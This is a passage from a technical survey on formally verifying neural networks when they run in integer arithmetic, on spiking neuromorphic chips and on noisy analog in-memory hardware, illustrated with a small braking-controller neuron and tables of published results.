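This property could not have been proved by bounding the deviation between the integer and exact scores. If a is just under 0.5625 and b just over 0.9375, the integer score is about 0.16 below the exact one, which is more than the 0.1 margin in the worst-corner proof. A verifier that analyses the integer function directly doesn't need that margin.

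### When two chips agree exactly

When a network computes in integers, the number of parallel threads and the batch size no longer affect a layer's total. Szász and colleagues mention integer arithmetic as another way to achieve practically sound verification, because its rounding error has a known limit. To produce the same result, two chips must still use the same rules for rounding and for totals that are too large.

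Overflow is usually avoidable. The product of two 8-bit numbers fits in 16 bits, and Henzinger and colleagues calculate that a sum of n products of k-bit numbers needs at most 2k + log₂(n) + 1 bits. A 32-bit register therefore cannot overflow when adding up to 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers. When a narrower register overflows, some chips wrap around to the most negative number, while others stay at the largest one. On chips that stay at the largest number, the result again depends on the order of addition. In 16 bits, (32,767 + 1) − 1 gives 32,766, while 32,767 + (1 − 1) gives 32,767.

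Even researchers who verify these networks use different rounding rules. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) describes rounding towards zero. Henzinger and colleagues round down. In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026), Debbas, Goubault and Putot round to the nearest whole number, with ties going to the even number.

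| Exact result, in steps | Towards zero | Down | Nearest, ties to even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −1.25 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The differences are easy to overlook. Giacobbe and colleagues define their rule as rounding towards zero, but the formula they give to their solver uses an arithmetic right shift, which rounds negative numbers down. They add the constant after rounding, so the cut-off at 0 does not always remove the discrepancy. For a total of −1.25 steps and a constant of 2, the output is 1 when rounding towards zero and 0 when rounding down. The cart's neuron is also sensitive to rounding. If the conversion software drops fractions instead of rounding to the nearest step, the constant becomes 0 even with steps of 0.125, and the property fails.

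Chips that follow the same rules for integer width, rounding and overflow give bit-identical results, so a proof about the integer function covers all of them except defective ones.

### Whether more bits make a network safer

An extra bit can make a property fail that held with fewer bits, as the neuron shows. With steps of 1 and ties rounded up, every permitted a and b becomes 1 and the score is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1, so the property holds. It fails with steps of 0.5 and 0.25, and holds again with steps of 0.125. If ties are rounded to the even number instead, a = 0.5 becomes 0, and the property also fails with steps of 1.

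Giacobbe and colleagues built a small network with the same behaviour and then looked for that behaviour in a real classifier. They trained a network of 890 neurons on MNIST, quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits, and translated every integer operation in each version into a formula about individual bits. A solver then searched for a small change to an image that would alter the network's answer. Each pixel could change by at most 1 brightness level out of 256 for the first 200 images and by at most 2 levels for another 100.

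They also ran Reluplex on the real-number version of the network to find out how often its results also held for the integer version. All the methods finished on 244 of the 300 images.

| Bits | Images classified correctly | Images proven robust | Robust in real numbers but not in integers | Median solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 18 minutes |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1 hour 29 minutes |
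| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 3 hours 41 minutes |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 8 hours 58 minutes |

The share of robust images never fell as the number of bits rose, as expected, but some individual images were robust at 7 bits and open to attack at 9 and 10. The 25% at 6 bits probably reflects lost accuracy more than subtle rounding effects, since that network misclassified over a quarter of the unmodified images. At 10 bits, the real-number proof was wrong about one image, and another image was open to attack in real numbers but robust in integers. Specific attacks carried over less reliably, since 20% of those found on the real-number network did not work on the 10-bit version.

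Quantization can also affect properties that ordinary testing doesn't reveal. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores and calculated the largest possible difference between the predictions for two students who differed only in gender. That difference was 15 points when the network was quantized to 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits, although the average error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 in every version.

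### The difficulty of exact proofs

The solving times in the table grow by half or more with almost every extra bit. To achieve these times, Giacobbe and colleagues rearranged each long sum into a balanced tree before passing it to the solver, which they could do because regrouping a sum of whole numbers doesn't change it. Without this step, the solver exceeded its 16-hour limit on every problem above 6 bits. The method could not handle a larger network, with 2,238 neurons, even at 7 bits.

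Henzinger and colleagues suspected that the problem was inherently harder, not just harder for existing tools. They proved that verifying a quantized network is PSPACE-hard if the property is a formula about individual bits. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. Computer scientists generally believe that its hardest problems, which include determining the winner of certain two-player games, are harder than the NP-complete ones.

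Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that this result is narrower than many readers assumed. If the network is already quantized, verification is NP-complete, as it is for real numbers. This holds even when the property is about individual bits, because a proposed counterexample is still easy to check. Verification becomes PSPACE-hard when the number of bits is a separate part of the input. A width of 1,000,000 takes seven digits to write, but the network then computes with million-bit numbers, so writing out a counterexample can take exponentially more space than stating the problem.

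Nobody builds such a chip, so the PSPACE result has little bearing on networks with 4, 8 or 16 bits. Henzinger and colleagues had noted that their language for properties was richer than most users need. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantized networks are possible without raising the asymptotic worst-case complexity. This is encouraging, but the computation needed in practice could still differ greatly.

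Much of that difference comes from the shape of the activation function. Once a verifier splits on a ReLU neuron, its bounds for that neuron are exact. The activation of an 8-bit neuron is a staircase with up to 256 levels. A verifier can bound the staircase with two parallel lines, half a step above and half a step below the unrounded value, but halving the neuron's input range usually leaves the lines just as far apart. The bounds become exact only when the whole range rounds to the same level. Otherwise each neuron can add as much as half a step of error, which later layers can magnify.

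Henzinger and colleagues made bit-exact solving faster by first calculating the range of each neuron with interval arithmetic. If a neuron can never reach one of its cut-offs, the formula can omit that case. They tested a 6-bit network with 52,650 parameters on MNIST images. The share of problems solved rose from 93% to 100% when each pixel could change by 1 level, and from 1% to 56% when each could change by 4. Omitting the unnecessary cases accounted for most of the gain.

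### What recent tools can do

Debbas and colleagues report that exact methods for quantized networks still scale poorly. They instead bound how far a quantized network's output can differ from the original's, which is a quicker task. Their tool represents a layer's possible values as a zonotope, a shape that records which neurons share sources of uncertainty. It accounts for rounding and clipping in a single step and adds constraints to tighten the shape.

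Debbas and colleagues tested ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits. The constrained version took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 0.56 for the established tool QEBVerif in its single-pass mode. When each input could vary by 3/256, it limited the difference to intervals with an average width of 1.4, compared with 8.5 for QEBVerif. At 26/256, its intervals were wider than QEBVerif's, at 706 compared with 435. At 19/256, the new tool's limits barely depended on the number of bits, which suggests that most of their width came from the method and not from the rounding. They did not measure how many safety properties these limits could prove.

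If a quantized network has few inputs, a much simpler proof is to run it on every possible combination of their values. The quantized ACAS Xu networks take five 8-bit numbers. When each can vary by up to 3/256 in either direction, there are at most 7⁵, or 16,807, combinations, and a computer can run them all in moments. Running all 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, about 1.1 trillion, would take 13 days at a million per second. This method can settle any property of the quantized network alone, but not how much it differs from the original, which accepts infinitely many inputs. The cart's neuron would have 65,536 possible inputs at 8 bits.

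Exhaustive checking is infeasible for images. If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image can take three values, there are about 10³⁷⁴ versions. The smallest format, with a single bit per neuron, makes the search easier in another way, because it turns verification into a satisfiability problem, which existing solvers handle very well. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) presents a solver for such networks that also produces proofs for an independent checker to verify. While building the checking process, its developers found and fixed a bug in the solver.

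*ProCerDCL* (2026) runs the finished program on random changes to an input and gives a statistical guarantee, so it needs no description of the chip's rounding. In tests on 8-bit networks compiled with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running networks on its GPUs, it reached a conclusion for 100 of 100 inputs in one setting and 99 in the other. An attacker who searched for harmful changes still succeeded on 55% and 65% of 300 inputs. Both results can hold because harmful changes can be rare among random ones but easy to find by searching.

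These tools either handle only a few hundred to a few thousand neurons or prove a weaker claim. Manino and colleagues note that verifiers for real-number networks can handle more than a million. For a small controller with few inputs, integer hardware is clearly the better choice, since the verified function is then the one the machine computes, and the drawbacks are small. For a large image network, the engineer may have to choose between a proof about the real-number version, which differs from what the machine computes, and no proof at all.

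### Integers and short floating-point numbers in large models

Large models can run in low precision without using integers. Manino and colleagues list BFloat16, a 16-bit format from Google, and FP8, an 8-bit format from Nvidia, Arm and Intel. Both are floating-point formats, so the order of additions can still change the result, and the sums in a network described as "8-bit" may not be exact.

Formats that use integers often mix them with floating-point numbers. *Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) describes a 4-bit format for a small image classifier. Each weight is a whole number from −7 to 7 multiplied by a scale, and each row of weights shares one scale. The whole numbers fit in 4 bits, but the scales and constants are floating-point numbers, so the network's calculations still involve rounding.

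Whether a property holds can depend on the choice of scale. For the cart's neuron, a simple method divides the largest weight by 7, which gives a scale of 2/7. The weight 2 becomes exactly 7 steps, but −1 becomes −3.5 steps. If this tie rounds to −4, the weight becomes about −1.14. The worst score is then 1 − 1.14 + 0.1 = −0.04, and the cart fails to brake. With a scale of 1, both weights are exact and the property holds.

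Language models that use 8-bit integers also mix integer and floating-point steps. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) studies why their results can differ when only the kernel changes, and derives conditions under which the integer part of the calculation is exact, so that any difference must come from the floating-point steps around it. Scaling factors that are powers of two would remove one source of error, because multiplying by them normally changes only a number's exponent. The paper tests such factors on a complete model but does not claim that they are a proven remedy, or that 8-bit integers make a whole model's results identical across kernels.

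## Spiking networks on neuromorphic chips

Converting a network to integer arithmetic changes its numbers but keeps its layers and weighted sums. Moving it to a neuromorphic chip usually means replacing its neurons with spiking ones, which retain part of their past input.

### A neuron with a memory

Most of these networks use leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Such a neuron stores a number called its potential. At each time step, it loses a fixed fraction of this potential, which is the leak, and then adds the weight of every input that has just spiked. If the total reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and resets its potential to 0. Otherwise it carries the potential over to the next step.

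Suppose the threshold is 1, and at every step the neuron keeps half its potential and receives 0.6. The potential is 0.6, then 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, then 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05, so the neuron spikes at the third step and starts again. If it receives 0.51 instead, the first spike comes at the sixth step. If it receives 0.5, the potential gets ever closer to 1 without reaching it, so the neuron never spikes.

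Ordinary data has to be turned into spikes first. *Edge Intelligence with Spiking Neural Networks* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes two common codings. In rate coding, an input of 0.6 gives a 60% chance of a spike at each step. This tolerates noise well but takes many spikes, which use energy. In temporal coding, a stronger input spikes earlier. In *Hardware Implementation of Spiking Neural Networks Using Time-To-First-Spike Encoding* (2020), an input I spikes once, at step (I_max − I)/I_max × T_max. If the largest input is 1 and the last step is 10, a radar echo of 0.5 spikes at step 5 and an echo of 0.6 at step 4.

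### The cart's neuron in spikes

Rate coding also works without randomness. An input neuron with no leak and a threshold of 1 receives the value a at every step. After a spike, it subtracts 1 from its potential instead of resetting to 0, so any excess over the threshold carries over. Over T steps it emits T × a spikes, rounded down. The cart's neuron divides the spike counts for a and b by T and uses the results to compute s = 2a − b + 0.1.

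With 4 steps, every a from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 2 spikes, which count as 0.5. Every b from 0.9 to 1.0 gives 3 or 4 spikes, which count as 0.75 or 1. The worst score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 + 0.1 = 0.1, so the property holds. With 5 steps, a = 0.5 should give 2.5 spikes but gives 2, which count as 0.4. The worst score is 2 × 0.4 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.1, so the cart fails to brake.

An even number of steps always represents 0.5 exactly, so the property holds. For an odd number of steps T, the worst score is 0.1 − 1/T, which is positive only when T is at least 11. The spike count also depends on the reset rule. If the input neuron reset to 0 after each spike, an echo of 0.6 would give 2 spikes in 5 steps instead of 3.

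### Why ordinary verifiers do not carry over

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation*, explain why certified bounds for ordinary networks do not transfer directly to spiking ones. Verifiers for ordinary networks rely on activation functions such as the ReLU, whose output changes gradually, but a spike is all or nothing. If a neuron's potential m lies between 0.2 and 1.1 and its threshold is 1, Liang and colleagues bound the spike from above with the line (m − 0.2)/0.8. At m = 0.9 the neuron is silent, but the bound is 0.875. Narrowing the range does not help if it still contains the threshold, because any such line has to reach 1 at the threshold.

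A verifier can avoid a loose linear bound by treating "spikes" and "stays silent" as separate cases. Because a neuron's membrane potential carries over from step to step, the verifier needs separate variables for each neuron at every step. A feed-forward ReLU network with 100 neurons requires at most 100 two-way case splits, while a spiking network of the same size run for 20 steps requires up to 2,000.

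Liang and colleagues used their bounds mainly for training. They report cutting the error under attack by up to 37.7%, with a 3.7% loss in ordinary accuracy. For inputs that arrive as spikes, such as those from an event camera, their certificate covers changes only at positions picked in advance, not every way of changing the same number of positions.

### Controllers as mixed-integer programs

In *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification*, Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) verified spiking versions of five small controllers, most of which balance pendulums or keep a car at a safe distance. They replaced each ReLU with a spiking neuron whose spikes have whole-number sizes. For example, a neuron with a potential of 4.6 and a threshold of 1 emits a spike of size 4 and keeps 0.6. The spiking controller's output is an average over all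 the steps, so it generally approaches the original's as the number of steps grows.

The property requires the spiking controller's output to stay within the range that an existing tool calculated for the original controller. Gupta and colleagues express the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets five variables per step, two of them whole numbers. The single-pendulum network has 50 hidden neurons, so they need 1,000 variables for 4 steps and 5,000 for 20. Gurobi, a general-purpose solver, then searches for a counterexample.

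| Controller | Hidden neurons | Most steps allowed | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear inverted pendulum | 10 | 25 | Holds with 10 steps | 0.07 seconds |
| Double pendulum | 50 | 25 | Holds with 6 steps | 3.7 seconds |
| Single pendulum | 50 | 20 | Fails with 4 to 20 steps | 0.19 seconds (4 steps) to 2.8 hours (20 steps) |
| Cruise control, 3 hidden layers | 60 | 5 | Fails with 3 to 5 steps | 7 minutes (3 steps) to 2.2 hours (5 steps) |
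| Cruise control, 5 hidden layers | Not stated | 5 | Fails with 3 to 5 steps | 17 minutes (3 steps) to 6.6 hours (4 steps) |

The search skipped step counts at which the controller was still too inaccurate. For the three failures, 500 random inputs were enough to find a violation, and the times are for calculating how far the output can stray. This calculation takes much longer as the number of steps increases.

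Accuracy did not guarantee safety. In one test of the double pendulum, the average error was within the limit at 3 steps, but 4 steps were needed to keep the output in its safe range. Adding steps did not always help either. The single pendulum's output had to stay below −0.543, but it could reach −0.485 with 7 steps, −0.425 with 8 and −0.510 with 20.

The controller has to finish within its control period, so the chip's speed limits how many steps it can take. The maximum is the control period divided by the chip's time per step, which Gupta and colleagues assumed rather than measured. A chip twice as fast would allow the single-pendulum controller 40 steps. That might bring its output into range, but the proof would probably be far beyond this method. The proofs also cover only a single decision, since Gupta and colleagues left the combined behaviour of the controller and the machine it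 steers to future work.

### Counting the states

Some researchers include randomness in the neuron model itself because biological neurons behave unpredictably. *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification* (Yao, De Maria and De Simone, 2025) uses a neuron whose probability of spiking rises in steps as its potential approaches and passes the threshold. After a spike, the neuron cannot fire for a while, then fires with reduced probability until it recovers. Its behaviour forms a Markov chain, a system in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The model checker PRISM can explore all the chain's states and calculate the probability of a specified behaviour.

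They checked circuits of one to three neurons. In one circuit, two neurons inhibit each other, and PRISM calculated in 372 milliseconds that, with probability 1, one of them eventually stops firing permanently while the other keeps firing. In another, two neurons excite a third. With suitable weights, a spike from the first neuron is certain to make the third fire eventually, even if the second never spikes. That check took 9 milliseconds.

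The contracts in the title are meant to make larger networks manageable. Under a contract, the whole network would meet its requirement if each small group of neurons responded reliably enough, so nobody would have to explore the whole network at once. Yao and colleagues say that checking such network-wide requirements is largely future work. *Modelling and Verifying Neuronal Archetypes in Rocq* (2025) also deals with small neuronal circuits, but uses a proof assistant.

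Without contracts, the number of states multiplies with every neuron, a problem known as state explosion. In *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc (2026) counted the states that chains of one to four neurons can reach. They then reduced the number by rounding the weights, which range from −100 to 100, to whole numbers from −3 to 3, and scaling the threshold to match.

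| Neurons in the chain | Exact weights, no recovery period | Exact weights, with recovery period | Rounded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| 2 | 23 | 246 | 11 |
| 3 | 275 | 13,180 | 28 |
| 4 | 6,917 | 362,289 | 88 |

The formula for the rounded model has no recovery period, so it should be compared with the exact model without one. For four neurons, rounding reduces the number of states by a factor of 79. Zandian Jazi and colleagues also quote a factor of about 89,500, but this counts every combination of values, including those the chain never reaches. They estimate that, with the recovery period included and 2 gigabytes of memory, rounding lets PRISM handle chains of up to eight neurons instead of four.

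Rounding can change how a neuron behaves. A neuron with a threshold of 80 fires when an input of weight 80 spikes, but that weight rounds to 2 and the threshold to 3, so the rounded neuron doesn't fire. Two inputs of weight 50 don't reach a threshold of 120 when both spike, but each weight rounds to 2 and the threshold to 4, so the rounded neuron fires.

Zandian Jazi and colleagues prove that such disagreements occur only in a "gray zone" around the threshold. For two inputs and a threshold of 120, the zone runs from about 87 to 187, which is most of the range where the neuron's behaviour is in question. Eliminating the zone would take more than 200 weight levels on each side of zero, which would erase the savings. The gray zone does not affect the guarantee that a rounded neuron below its threshold never fires again once its input stops.

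### Networks that spike once

Temporal coding can produce a function that is much friendlier to verifiers. Singh, Montúfar and Kutyniok (2026), in *Polyhedral Geometry of Time-to-First-Spike Neural Networks*, study networks in which each neuron spikes at most once and time is continuous. An input spike at time tᵢ makes the receiving neuron's potential rise at a steady rate wᵢ from then on. The neuron fires when the potential reaches its threshold θ, that is, at the time t for which

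w₁ × relu(t − t₁) + w₂ × relu(t − t₂) + … = θ.

If a neuron has a threshold of 1 and two inputs of weight 1 that spike at t₁ and t₂, it fires at the smallest of 1 + t₁, 1 + t₂ and (1 + t₁ + t₂)/2. The first two apply if only one input arrives before the neuron fires, and the third if both do. With spikes at 0 and 0.5, the neuron fires at 0.75. Singh and colleagues show that if all weights are positive, the whole network computes a continuous piecewise linear function, like a ReLU network.

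This suggests that existing ReLU tools could be reused, although Singh and colleagues study how many linear pieces such networks have, not how to verify them. A single neuron with d inputs has 2ᵈ − 1 pieces, over a million for 20 inputs, so a verifier should not list them. A solver like Reluplex would not need to list them, since the firing condition consists of linear equations and one ReLU per input. A bound propagation tool would need a new rule, because the unknown t appears inside the ReLUs. How fast either would be is an open question.

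Negative weights can break the continuity. An inhibiting spike can postpone or prevent firing if it arrives just before the potential reaches the threshold, but has no effect if it arrives just after. The cart's neuron has a weight of −1 on b, so it falls outside the theorem. But an engineer could feed it 1 − b, a measure of how obstructed the floor is, with a weight of +1. If the two input spikes arrive at times 1 − a and b, with weights 2 and 1, and the threshold is 0.9, then the potential at time 1 would be 2a + 1 − b, which is above 0.9 exactly when s is above 0. So the cart should brake if the neuron fires before time 1.

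With positive weights, later inputs can only delay the output. For the latest permitted inputs, a = 0.5 and b = 1.0, the neuron fires at time 0.95, so it meets the deadline for every permitted input. On a chip that updates in steps of 0.1, however, the potential is 0.8 at time 0.9 and 1.0 at time 1, so the neuron doesn't fire until time 1, after the deadline.

### From the model to the chip

All these proofs concern mathematical models of spiking neurons. A digital neuromorphic chip typically stores potentials as whole numbers or fixed-point numbers, and its rounding errors can build up in a neuron's memory. For example, a neuron might keep 90% of its potential at each step, receive an input of 11 and spike when its potential reaches 105. In exact arithmetic, it spikes at step 30. If the chip rounds down after each leak, the neuron never spikes, because its potential stops rising at 101,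 where 90% rounds down to 90 and adding 11 gives 101 again.

Designers of neuromorphic chips check them by testing. *AIGOR* (2026) describes a neuromorphic design running on a reconfigurable chip, whose spikes the designers compared with those of a software simulator. Where rounding errors built up, they accepted statistical agreement between the two. *Constructive community race* (2025), on simulations of brain tissue, recommends comparing statistics from the start. Statistical agreement is a reasonable standard for neuroscience, but a safety property can depend on one spike. *A Time-Multiplexed Spiking Neural Network Accelerator with Pipelined Readout for FPGA Inference* (2026) compares a simulated circuit with its Python model by their accuracy on 1,000 handwritten digits, but the two could be equally accurate and still disagree on individual images.

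The best-known neuromorphic chip is probably Loihi, which Intel introduced in 2018. According to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024), it supports up to 130,000 neurons, and its successor, Loihi 2, followed in 2021. *Learning Scalable Temporal Representations in Spiking Neural Networks Without Labels* (2025) compares a spiking image classifier in PyTorch and in Lava-DL, Intel's software for Loihi. Accuracy was lower in Lava-DL, at 84.9% compared with 85.6% on one dataset and 66.1% compared with 67.3% on another. The results are labeled "Loihi", but the description mentions only the software, so they may not come from a physical chip. Searches of preprints found no proof that a spiking network has a safety property when it runs on Loihi or any other physical neuromorphic chip, though one may exist elsewhere.

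Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, tested a spiking network with 3.3 million parameters on 100 recordings of spoken words. He tried every way of moving one unit of input to the neighbouring 5-millisecond slot, a total of 725,070 changes. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 84.00% to 84.54%, but 13 of the 84 correctly classified recordings had at least one change that made the answer wrong. For the other 71, the test showed that no such change made the answer wrong. That result holds only for changes of that size and for the program and machine he used, since even conventional machines can give different results for the same spiking network.

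Dikmen then took the 25,820 changes that had altered the answer and reran them on both a GPU and an ordinary processor. The results differed for 26. In the original program, the order of recordings within a batch also affected the answers, because some of the spiking neurons let one recording influence another. Keeping the recordings separate removed 531 such changes of answer.

The missing proof looks feasible for small controllers on a fully digital neuromorphic chip. Someone would have to add the chip's number format, rounding and reset rules, and spike delivery order to an encoding like that of Gupta and colleagues, then show that the chip matches the encoding. Neuromorphic chips with analog neurons lack such exact rules because noise affects the neurons' potentials.

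## Analog chips that compute inside memory

An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as a physical property of a memory device and multiplies by it where it is stored. Noise therefore disturbs the weights, not just the potentials, as in a neuromorphic chip with analog neurons. Designers accept this to save energy, because a conventional processor keeps its weights in one place and calculates in another, and moving numbers between the two takes a lot of time and power.

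### The neuron as a current

The main component is a crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory device at each crossing. Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), in *On the Reliability of Computing-in-Memory Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks*, explain how it multiplies a list of inputs by a matrix of weights. Engineers program each device to a conductance g, a measure of how easily current passes through it, and the chip applies the inputs as voltages to the horizontal wires. The products add up as currents in each vertical wire:

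I = V₁g₁ + V₂g₂ + …

All the columns do this at once, so the chip multiplies by the whole matrix in a single step.

A conductance can't be negative, so designers typically represent each weight with a pair of devices and subtract one current from the other. For the cart's neuron, s = 2a − b + 0.1, suppose 0.2 volts represents an input of 1 and 50 microsiemens represents a weight of 1, so 10 microamperes represents a score of 1. At the worst corner, where a = 0.5 and b = 1.0, the positive column receives 10 microamperes from the weight 2 and 1 microampere from the constant. The negative column receives 10 microamperes from the weight −1. The difference is 1 microampere, which represents a score of 0.1 and matches the formula.

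A converter then turns the current into a digital number. Converters are large and use a lot of power, so several columns share one, and chips generally work with only 4 to 8 bits. An 8-bit converter that covers the neuron's full range of scores, from −0.9 to 2.1, has steps of about 0.012 and can be wrong by up to 0.006. A 4-bit converter has steps of 0.2 and can be wrong by up to 0.1, which is the neuron's entire margin.

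### Where the errors come from

The same programming pulse sets different devices to different conductances, and even a single device responds differently each time. The usual remedy is write-verify, in which the programming circuit applies a short pulse, reads the conductance and repeats until it is close enough to the target. Yan and colleagues report that this brings the error below 1%. Write-verify is slow, but a chip that only runs an already trained network rarely needs it.

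Reading also adds noise. Heat makes charge carriers jitter, producing a random current with a standard deviation of √(4kTΔf/R), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature, Δf the bandwidth and R the resistance. Because the current I consists of separate electrons, there is also shot noise of √(2qIΔf), where q is the charge of an electron. At room temperature and a bandwidth of 100 megahertz, the two together are about 0.03 microamperes for the neuron, compared with its margin of 1 microampere. Random telegraph noise is more troublesome. It occurs when a device traps a charge carrier and later releases it, making the device's resistance jump between two values. Yan and colleagues describe it as a major cause of faults in these memories.

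Stored values also drift. Many analog chips use phase-change memory, which stores values in a material that switches between disordered and crystalline states and can hold levels in between. In *Characterization and Programming Algorithm of Phase Change Memory Cells*, Antolini, Franchi Scarselli and colleagues (2021) measured cells in a technology that STMicroelectronics designed for automotive use. They looked for programming pulses that would reduce low-frequency noise, drift and differences between cells. Changes in temperature and supply voltage also add errors, according to *Noisy Machines* (Zhou, Kadambi and colleagues, 2020).

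| Source of error | When it changes | What measuring the finished chip can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Each time someone programs the chip | The error in each weight |
| Read noise and amplifier noise | At every use | Only how large it tends to be |
| Converter rounding | Never, if the converter works ideally | A fixed limit |
| Drift | Over hours, days and weeks | The error at that moment |
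| Temperature and supply voltage | With the surroundings | The error under the test conditions |

If a chip's only errors came from programming its memory cells, it would compute one fixed function, slightly different from the intended one, and a verifier could analyse it. But the chip also has noise that recurs with each use, so it computes a slightly different function every time. Engineers usually model this noise as Gaussian, which has no upper limit, so a guarantee that covers it has to be statistical.

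### How much error the neuron can bear

Suppose first that the errors do have a limit, and each stored number can be wrong by up to a fraction p. The worst chip stores 2 and 0.1 too low and the weight on b too high, which gives a lowest score of

2(1 − p) × 0.5 − (1 + p) × 1.0 + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 − 2.1p.

With errors of 4%, the worst case is 0.016 and the property holds, but with errors of 5% the worst case is −0.005 and the cart can fail to brake. The limit is 0.1/2.1, or about 4.8%. In many designs a digital circuit adds the constant, which raises the limit to 5%.

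Write-verify at 1% leaves a worst case of 0.079, so programming errors alone wouldn't endanger this neuron. An 8-bit converter would take another 0.006.

Some studies limit the error by a fixed amount instead of a percentage. If each of the three numbers can be wrong by up to δ, the lowest possible score is 0.1 − 2.5δ. With δ = 0.03, that score is 0.025, so the property still holds.

### Worst cases that random trials miss

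Networks with many weights fare much worse under errors of that size. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises work in which the worst combination of small weight errors drives a network's error rate close to 100%. Yan, Hu and Shi reported the original experiments in *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*. They assumed that write-verify keeps every weight within ±0.03 of its target and searched for the combination of errors that gives the lowest accuracy on a set of test images.

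The number of correct answers changes in jumps, so it gives a search no direction. Yan and colleagues replaced it with a quantity that changes gradually with the weights, then applied gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. They compared the results with 100,000 trials, each with a new set of random errors within the same limits.

| Network and images | Accuracy without errors | Lowest in 100,000 random trials | Lowest found by the search |
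|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.12% | 97.34% | 7.35% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.31% | 60.12% | 4.27% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.14% | 88.77% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.23% | 25.33% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.75% | 43.98% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59% | 66.43% | 0.06% |

The random trials were also far slower. For VGG-16 they took about 218 days of computing, and the search took less than 3.

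Random trials miss these cases because random errors mostly cancel. Suppose a sum has 10,000 products, each wrong by up to 1 unit in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. If every product is wrong by the full unit in the same direction, the sum is wrong by 10,000. Across random draws, the standard deviation of the total error is only about 58, and the largest error in 100,000 draws would be around 250, or 2.5% of the worst case.

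In the worst LeNet, most weights were either unchanged or wrong by the full 0.03. Most of its errors were digits misread as 1. Its average confidence was 0.90 when it was wrong and 0.47 when it was right, so a monitor that blocked low-confidence answers would have blocked mostly correct ones.

Two remedies had limited success. To keep worst-case accuracy within 5 percentage points of the original, write-verify had to hold the weights to ±0.009 for LeNet, ±0.003 for ConvNet and ±0.005 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Programming weights that precisely would take extremely long. Training each network against its own worst errors raised LeNet's worst-case accuracy to 98.26% with weight errors of up to ±0.03, but ResNet-18 reached only 34.84% on CIFAR-10 and 7.41% on Tiny ImageNet.

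The search found actual failures, so any sound verifier that has to allow for every error within ±0.03 must refuse to certify these networks as they stand, however tight it is. It is unclear whether a real chip would ever come close to such a combination of errors. The physics does not favour the worst error for each weight, and Qin and colleagues say that such cases may be exceedingly rare. But Yan and colleagues assumed that devices err independently. Fabrication defects affect neighbouring devices, and even whole chips, together, so their errors may cancel less because they point the same way.

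Qin and colleagues therefore prefer a percentile, such as the accuracy that 99% of chips reach, to the absolute worst case. In a fleet of 1,000 carts, about ten chips would fall below that accuracy. The percentile works as a design target, but someone still has to identify those chips.

They also describe SWIM, a method that applies write-verify only to the weights whose errors matter most. The cart's neuron shows why this can work. If write-verify holds the weights 2 and −1 to within 1%, the constant can be off by almost 80% before the property fails.

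### Resistance to attack on a real chip

Noise is not always a drawback. In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) ran an image classifier on an IBM research chip with 64 cores that can store about 4.2 million weights in phase-change memory. They tested it against three attacks that make small changes to the images. One follows the network's gradients, another alters square patches by trial and error, and the third changes only a few pixels.

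All three attacks turned correct answers into wrong ones less often on the chip than when the same classifier ran in ordinary software or on a simulated digital chip with 4-bit weights. An attacker normally tunes a change in the input to fool one fixed function, but the chip computes a slightly different function each time.

The protection had a price in ordinary accuracy.

| Where the classifier ran | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
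|---|---|
| Original network in software | 88.42% |
| Network retrained to tolerate noise, in software | 87.80% |
| Simulated digital chip, 4-bit weights | 86.56% |
| Simulated analog chip | 84.85% |
| Physical analog chip | 84.31% |

Lammie and colleagues had prepared these first attacks on a simulation of the chip. They then gave the attacker full access to the hardware. The attacker estimated the real weights by running 2,000 multiplications on each crossbar, and used the estimates to attack 1,000 test images. These attacks worked better than the ones from the simulation, but less well than attacks on the simulated digital chip. In simulation, a language model with about 125 million parameters, too large for the chip, showed a similar benefit.

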